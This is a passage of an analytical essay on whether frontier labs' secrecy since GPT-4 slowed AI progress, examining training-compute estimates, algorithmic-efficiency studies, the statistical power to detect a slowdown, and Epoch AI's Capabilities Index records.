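GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later, so compute grew 4.5× a year. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as GPT-4 and came out 2.3 years later, which is 3.9× a year. Growth in the largest training runs therefore seems to have slowed a little after March 2023, but this depends on which models are counted. Measured to Grok 3, which came out five months before Grok 4 and used nearly as much compute, growth was 5.0× a year. Without xAI's models, the largest run is Claude Opus 4, and growth drops to about 2.5× a year.

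Trends fitted to many models are steadier than a line between two record-holders. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Of the two record-to-record rates, 4.5× is within that range and 3.9× is just below it.

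Epoch AI also looked for dates when growth in training compute changed, using data up to May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any time, it found that growth slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. That was close to the launch of GPT-3 and almost three years before the GPT-4 report. The analysis excluded any date that left fewer than ten models on one side, so it could easily have missed a change in 2023.

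There is little data on training compute after mid-2025. In September 2026 the summary of findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but its record for data centres was out of date, so the Grok 4 entry may be too. If Grok 4 was still the largest run then, the compute used in the largest run had grown only 2.5× a year since GPT-4. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 would have led to a run of between 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date. Labs may have trained a model that large without disclosing it. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

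### Estimating compute when a lab is silent

If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training text, anyone can count the operations, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, prefers this approach. When those inputs are missing, researchers can work from the hardware instead. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula:

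training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed that chips reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips often wait for data from memory or from each other.

The inputs for GPT-4 come from a leak. In July 2023 Longport (2023), a financial news site, reported that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Commentators credited the details to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and data centres, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. The leak put utilisation at 32% to 36%. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the calculation runs as follows:

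1. 25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
2. 95 days is 8.2 million seconds, so the chips could have done at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. At 34% utilisation, they did 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The leaked total was 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch lists 2.1 × 10²⁵. The agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because all three figures use the same inputs. If OpenAI had used 10,000 chips instead, the total would be 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

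Counting the operations used in training would be no easier. SemiAnalysis described GPT-4 as a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, with more than a trillion parameters in total. An outsider would need to know the total number of parameters, how many were active for each token, and the amount of training text.

Epoch's guide puts GPT-4's training compute in the least certain of its three classes, "speculative", because the estimate relies on secondhand reports. Epoch expects the true value to be within a factor of 31 of a speculative estimate nine times out of ten. Taken literally, that gives a range from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because if the true figure were three times the estimate, with the same training time and utilisation, 75,000 A100s would have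 had to work on one model.

Disclosures by the start-up Inflection provide one partial check on the leaked figure for GPT-4's training compute. Inflection said that Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and later that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have got its figure for GPT-4 from the same leak.

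Even a threefold error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute would distort the comparison of growth before and after the GPT-4 report. GPT-4 ends one period and starts the other, so an error that raises one growth rate lowers the other.

| GPT-4's true compute (FLOP) | Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.0× a year | 6.3× a year |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× a year | 3.9× a year |
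| 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.7× a year | 2.4× a year |

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, the figure that matters most to this comparison, so the table needs more than one row.

Grok 4's training compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and warned that xAI's statements about the training are often vague. With that many chip-hours, a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would mean the chips averaged about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is above the typical range.

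### Estimates from benchmark scores

For many closed models, no training compute figure has even leaked, so Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. It takes models with known training compute, plots their scores on each benchmark against that compute and fits a curve. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figure for models that had one and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error was larger for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴.

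These estimates can't show whether secrecy slowed the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab finds an unpublished method that doubles its efficiency, and trains a model on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model will score as well as a typical one trained on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute estimate will be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the efficiency gain will look like extra compute. Likewise, if a lab fell behind in efficiency because it couldn't read its rivals' research, its model would score lower, the compute estimate would fall, and its efficiency would look normal. Epoch advises researchers to leave these figures out of any study that compares benchmarks with compute.

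Different methods give very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Its benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the model needed more compute than one cluster held and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the run would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also suggests a larger run than the benchmark scores imply, because it estimates that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

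Secrecy has made compute estimates much less reliable for some labs than for others. In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It had high-precision estimates for nine of these models, none of which came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gave no number for another eight, all from OpenAI or Google.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

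Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Labs train a model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict text, and in post-training, the lab teaches it to answer questions and solve problems. Until about 2024, pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. This changed with reasoning models, when labs learned to get large gains from more reinforcement learning in post-training. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training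 and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the post-training data, the spare compute for experiments and the time, because Anthropic's models were ahead on coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute. Labs could then keep increasing post-training compute only by making the whole training run bigger.

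GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch. That is growth of at most about 1.6× a year, whereas 5× a year would have given a 56-fold increase. The largest runs kept growing, but they did not always produce the best models. A benchmark curve that follows the best model of each year therefore reflects much less growth in training compute than the 5× trend suggests.

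### More chips and longer runs

Labs increase training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the number of chips has probably contributed the most since 2018. All three cost money, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016.

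The supply of AI chips jumped just as labs stopped publishing. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. These rates are for new chips, and the world's total stock of AI computing power still tripled in 2025 because each year's additions were so much larger than the existing stock.

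The leading labs have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. The end-of-2025 figure was only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, so OpenAI had room to expand faster than chip production for a few more years.

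The chips that labs bought in the 2023 rush were ready for training in 2024 and 2025, when secrecy should have begun to slow progress. The added hardware would have raised benchmark scores at about the same time as the loss of shared research held them back, which makes a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret.

Hardware alone does not explain why no training run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. At 35% utilisation, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, eight times Grok 4's total. Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Labs may be using their capacity for experiments, serving customers or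 training several smaller models.

Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to this. This trend has a limit because a longer run, though it does more operations, has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If a lab wants a model by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, it gets the most effective compute from a run of 1/g years. Epoch uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 1.35-fold gain in chip performance per dollar, which give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a run of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, labs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

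The limit on the length of a training run also depends on how fast methods improve. If secrecy cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3× to 2.4×, as in the five-lab example, the best length would rise from 8.6 to 10.2 months, because a lab would lose less by committing to its current methods. Secrecy could therefore slightly increase training compute, although the change would be too small to detect in the data.

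### What the compute series can test

Steady growth in training compute doesn't show how much secrecy slowed progress, because labs buy their compute. Secrecy could directly affect compute growth only through engineering knowledge. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together is hard, and a lab that doesn't know how others do it may get less from the same hardware. But utilisation typically ranges from 30% to 50%, a factor of 1.7, which equals only about four months of growth at 5× a year.

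The series is more useful for judging whether bigger training runs hid a slowdown. In the five-lab example, training compute would have had to grow 6.2× a year instead of 5× to cancel the loss from secrecy. The estimates show no such acceleration. The largest runs would show it only if GPT-4 used about a third of the compute that Epoch estimates, and compute for the best-performing models grew far more slowly. If benchmark scores kept rising at their old pace after 2023, larger final training runs are unlikely to be the main reason.

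It is harder to rule out that labs responded to secrecy by running more experiments to rediscover what their rivals already knew. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, but data on final training runs leaves experiments out. Any extra experiments would add to the labs' total spending on compute without appearing in the table of models.

Errors in compute estimates matter most for measuring algorithmic efficiency. If an estimate is double the true figure, the model looks half as efficient as it is. In the five-lab example, three years of secrecy would leave efficiency at a little over half the level it would have reached with open publication. That gap of just under twofold is smaller than the average 2.2-fold error in a single compute estimate from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to disclose their training compute,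 partly so that outsiders could tell how much progress came from scale and how much from new algorithms. Until more developers do, the most reliable measurements of efficiency have to come from those such as Meta and DeepSeek, whose papers give the inputs.

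## Gains in training efficiency

If secrecy slowed research, the effect should be clearest in algorithmic efficiency, which grew 19% more slowly in the five-lab example. Several estimates cover the years since labs stopped publishing, and almost all are higher than the baseline from the years before. But they measure different things, and their ranges are much too wide to detect a slowdown of that size.

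### The rate up to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, is the usual baseline. The team measured performance by a model's loss on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. Researchers had tested models on these collections for many years, so the team could compare a model from 2012 with one from 2023.

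They started with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. DeepMind researchers had published this one in 2022 in a paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants. A bigger model shrinks the middle term, and more training data shrinks the last one.

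Ho and colleagues then treated better methods as if they increased a model's size and training data. A model with N parameters published in year Y has an effective size of N × exp(n(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is a reference year and n is the yearly rate at which methods improve the use of parameters. Its effective data is D × exp(d(Y − Y₀)), where D is the amount of training data and d is the yearly rate at which methods improve the use of data. If methods had never improved, n and d would both be zero, and old and new models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, would have the same loss.

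To estimate the two rates, the team gathered test results for over 400 models from some 200 papers and kept about 230 that had a parameter count, a data size and a publication date. They tested around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

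Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. The central estimates are n = 0.06 and d = 0.90 a year, which sum to 0.96. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. The team's own median was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between size and data is unreliable because fits that give a higher n give a lower d, but the sum varies much less.

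The halving time is 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, as rounded in the paper's summary. A halving time of T months means a yearly gain of 2^(12/T), so efficiency rose about 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. The unrounded figures give 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

This baseline covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It also doesn't separate gains from cleaner data from gains from better use of the same data. Its interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by one of the study's researchers, gives a range of 1.5× to 64× a year after a data update, with the same central estimate. The essay also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula falsely assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given date. This error could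 make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year, using each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year of the Transformer paper. They warned that the test was "statistically under-powered", meaning that it could easily miss a real change. Their data end in 2023, so the test does not cover the period after the GPT-4 report.

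### Progress at the frontier

Efficiency gains at the frontier are harder to observe than catch-up progress. Measuring them means estimating how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the newest model. Nobody trains an old design at the scale of a new frontier model to find out, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. With catch-up progress, later developers actually match earlier models, so anyone who knows the compute used for each can compare the two.

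Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the frontier rate with models released since 2023. Two of the five researchers work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study, but the data came from Epoch AI's own collection of benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number, C, for each model. Then they related it to training compute, F:

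C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods. The term b represents the quality of the methods, which should rise over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

To find k, the team needed groups of models built with the same recipe at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a training efficiency gain of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6× a year.

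That figure depends heavily on which group of Meta models supplies k.

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The team doubted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, so their overall range runs from 1× to 50×. Other choices also changed the central estimate. It fell to 2.7× a year when they found k from every model with a compute estimate. They thought this was probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit counts some of the gain from methods as a gain from compute. The central estimate rose to 9× when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

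### Catching up with earlier models

The most detailed estimate of catch-up progress is in Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of several thresholds on the index, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models is the rate at which the compute needed to reach the threshold fell.

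The median across thresholds was 16× a year. The weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, which is rounded to "60×" in the title. After considering other research, Scher's best guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Some of the slopes are fitted to very few models. At a threshold of 45, the fitted gain was about 30,000× a year, because xAI's Grok-3 reached that level first with a great deal of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. At a threshold of 50, the gain was 2.1× a year, based on two models released five weeks apart. GPT-4 is the first model on the line at the four lowest thresholds, so those slopes all depend on the leaked estimate of its compute. When Scher kept only the models with the most reliable compute figures, which excluded GPT-4, the gain at a threshold of 10 fell from 70× a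 year to 1.2×. The median across all thresholds hardly changed, at 13× a year.

A critic replying to the post argued that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the results, since both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections remained. Newer models may look more efficient than they are, because developers increasingly tune them to well-known benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering, which the training figure leaves out. Still, the two made fairly similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall over the next year, with Scher predicting 20× and the critic about 13×.

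Ho and colleagues (2025) had tried nearly the same method and put it in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they considered the method unreliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

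### Why the newer figures are higher

Much of the apparent speed-up after labs stopped publishing, from 2.8× a year to 6×, 10× or 16×, probably comes from differences in what each study counts.

Reasoning models are the clearest case. The roughly tenfold efficiency gain behind GPT-5's smaller training run also appears in an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025), cited in Epoch AI's essay, for benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The pre-2023 baseline could not include a gain of this kind, but later benchmark-based estimates do. At the old rate of 2.8× a year, it would have taken more than two years. A tenfold gain is also large compared with any plausible loss from secrecy. If secrecy cut the yearly gain from 2.8× to 2.3×, labs would fall behind by a factor of about 1.2 each year, and the shortfall would take more than 11 years to reach tenfold.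 OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1-preview, but these figures do not establish whether labs would have found it sooner or later under open publication.

Training data is another likely source of efficiency gains. At a gain of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's essay points out that the two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Labs now filter their text heavily and train on text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used for the larger model, so distillation looks like a pure gain in efficiency. Distillation helps developers who are catching up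 much more than those at the frontier, who have no better model to learn from.

Some of the measured gain may also come from bigger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for the decade or so up to 2023. They trained small models with and without particular features, such as newer ways of normalising data inside the network, and measured how much compute each feature saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, the features and the switch to the Transformer saved 7.9×, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7×. Other inventions from the literature added less than 10×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

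Their explanation is that the most important inventions save more compute as models get bigger. They trained Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading design for language before the Transformer) at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla paper's advice on balancing model size against data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

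The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion, and Epoch AI notes that the projection covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the projection is roughly right, labs that kept training larger models after 2023 would have kept gaining from the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, both public by 2022. Even if nobody had invented anything new, these models would show steady algorithmic progress when measured against LSTMs and none when measured against a Transformer built with Chinchilla's advice. Secrecy could then slow progress very little for several years, and a great deal once a lab kept an invention as important as the Transformer to itself.

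### Why prices are a poor substitute

Since labs no longer disclose training compute, the price of using a model can seem like a good substitute, because prices are public even for closed models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

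However, prices fall because chips get cheaper, competition lowers margins, and engineers find ways to run the same model with less hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining price decline was about 3× a year, but it reflects gains in the efficiency of running models, not training them. Secrecy could have slowed gains in training efficiency while the efficiency of running models rose rapidly, or the other way round.

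Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. But it cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens to answer.

The results also vary widely with how researchers count. Scher's own calculation of prices per token gave a median fall of 37× a year and a weighted average of 82×. Epoch AI found falls of 9×, 40× and 900× a year at three levels of capability.

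### What the estimates have in common

The table compares the main estimates of training efficiency. The ranges for Scher and Epoch AI's essay are 80% intervals based on judgement.

| Estimate | Models from | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 2023–2025 | Frontier progress on combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
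| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison | 2023–2025 | Catch-up progress on combined benchmarks | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catch-up progress on the Intelligence Index | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's essay | Recent years | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The baseline in the first row is not directly comparable with the other rows. It measures loss on fixed texts, while the others use benchmark scores, which post-training can raise and developers can target. The baseline also covers models of every size, many from academic papers, while the later studies follow either the most capable models or the cheapest at each level of performance.

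The later studies also rely on Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers whose papers allow reliable compute figures. If a closed lab finds a better method and keeps it secret, the gain does not enter the data until one of these developers finds it too. The estimates therefore reflect what is publicly known and how quickly others catch up much more closely than they reflect progress inside the leading labs.

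The missing models can also distort the catch-up rate. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok-3's level and plausibly used less compute. Because o1's compute is unknown, the line starts at Grok-3 instead, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper. The critic thought that leaving out closed models would usually make progress look too slow instead.

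The closed labs themselves provide little evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was "maybe ~4x/year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares his figure with the 2024 baseline and the 3× estimate from open models' prices, and notes that all three imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess, the baseline describes pre-training up to 2023, and the price-based estimate describes the cost of running models.

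OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release allows a rare comparison within one closed lab. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and scored much better on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models to calculate a training efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which is in line with the old baseline. But this is an average over five years, nearly three of them before the GPT-4 report, so it could hide a slowdown after 2023.

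### Whether anyone could detect a 19% slowdown

To detect a secrecy tax as large as the one in the five-lab example, these estimates would need to be precise enough to show a difference of 0.20 in the annual growth rate, measured in natural logarithms. Suppose efficiency grew 2.8× a year before the change and 19% more slowly afterwards. The logarithmic rate would fall from 1.04 a year to 0.84, which is 2.3× a year, and the halving time would lengthen from 8 months to just under 10.

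The baseline's interval of 1.8× to 5.3× is 0.59 to 1.66 in natural logarithms, a width of 1.07. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.27. If researchers could estimate the rate after 2023 with the same method and precision, the difference between the two periods would have a standard error of 0.27 × √2 = 0.39. The slowdown is only half that standard error. An ordinary statistical test would detect it about 8% of the time, compared with a false positive rate of 5% if nothing had changed.

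The test could also miss much larger slowdowns. In the worst case in the five-lab table, where almost nothing reached rival labs and findings added up without overlap, algorithmic progress slowed by 70%, which the test would detect about half the time. If algorithmic progress had stopped completely, the test would miss it about a quarter of the time. Detecting the 19% slowdown with 80% reliability would require standard errors about five and a half times smaller. With data of the same quality, that would take about 30 times as many models, or nearly 7,000 in each period.

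These figures are generous because they assume the original interval is correct. With the later range of 1.5× to 64×, the standard error more than triples. The benchmark-based method is no better. In its formula, raising k from 0.168 to 0.207 while b improves at the same pace has the same effect as a 19% slowdown. Across the three Llama families, k already varies from 0.12 to 0.20.

One version of the benchmark-based method gives a narrow interval. Ho and colleagues (2025) took k from all models and tracked the models with the best methods, which gave a gain of 3.5× a year, with an interval of 2.6× to 4.8×. That interval would exclude 2.3×, but it doesn't account for the known bias in k. The estimate also can't show whether gains slowed, because their data before 2023 are too sparse to give an earlier rate on the same scale.

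### Catch-up progress before and after

Catch-up progress offers a closer comparison, because researchers have applied almost the same method to both periods. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for models that matched Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively, or efficiency gains of 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× a year. For models released since 2023, the medians are about 10× and 16× a year.

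Secrecy should have slowed catch-up progress more than progress at the frontier, but these figures suggest the opposite. Part of the increase must come from reasoning models. If their tenfold gain is spread over the two and a half years of Scher's data, it accounts for about 2.5× a year, leaving roughly 4× to 6× a year. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks would account for some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much. The remaining progress could be about as fast as before 2023, or somewhat slower.

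These numbers are hard to reconcile with a severe slowdown among followers. The worst case in the five-lab table would have cut a yearly gain of 3.3× to about 1.4×, and distillation and benchmark tuning would have to supply a further threefold or fourfold gain every year. A 19% loss would have reduced it to about 2.7×, which is well within the uncertainty. The comparison mostly covers developers who still publish and can read one another's papers, so it is weaker evidence about labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

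## Benchmark scores since GPT-4

Benchmark scores avoid the main weakness of the efficiency estimates, because anyone with access to a model can test it without knowing its training compute. The scores can therefore cover closed labs, whose compute figures are missing or unreliable. But Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer differ. To compare models over a longer period, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

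### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has an ability, C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

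| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range.

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. It works out how hard a benchmark is from the results of models that took several benchmarks. It makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date or training compute, so it doesn't build in a steady rise in ability. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing.

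Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, so only differences between models' scores have meaning. It intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Each new test result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated ability of every model tested on it. Scores therefore change when Epoch AI refits the index, even for models that nobody has retested. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an edition with models up to December 2025 and 126.2 in the edition of 1 September 2026. Globaia, whose website charts Epoch AI's data, listed GPT-4 at 122 in November 2026. Subtracting GPT-4's score in one edition from the newest model's score in another can give an error of several points, so all the scores in a comparison should come from one edition.

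The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models may tune them to particular tests more aggressively than other developers do. Scores on older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, so the early part of the index depends more on what companies chose to publish. A single number may also be too simple. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, refits the scores with four separate skills per model, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

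### The record from GPT-4 to late 2026

The table lists every model that set a new record in Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026. Each interval should contain the model's true score nine times out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are used to set the scale.

| Release | Model | Lab | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
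| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
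| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed |
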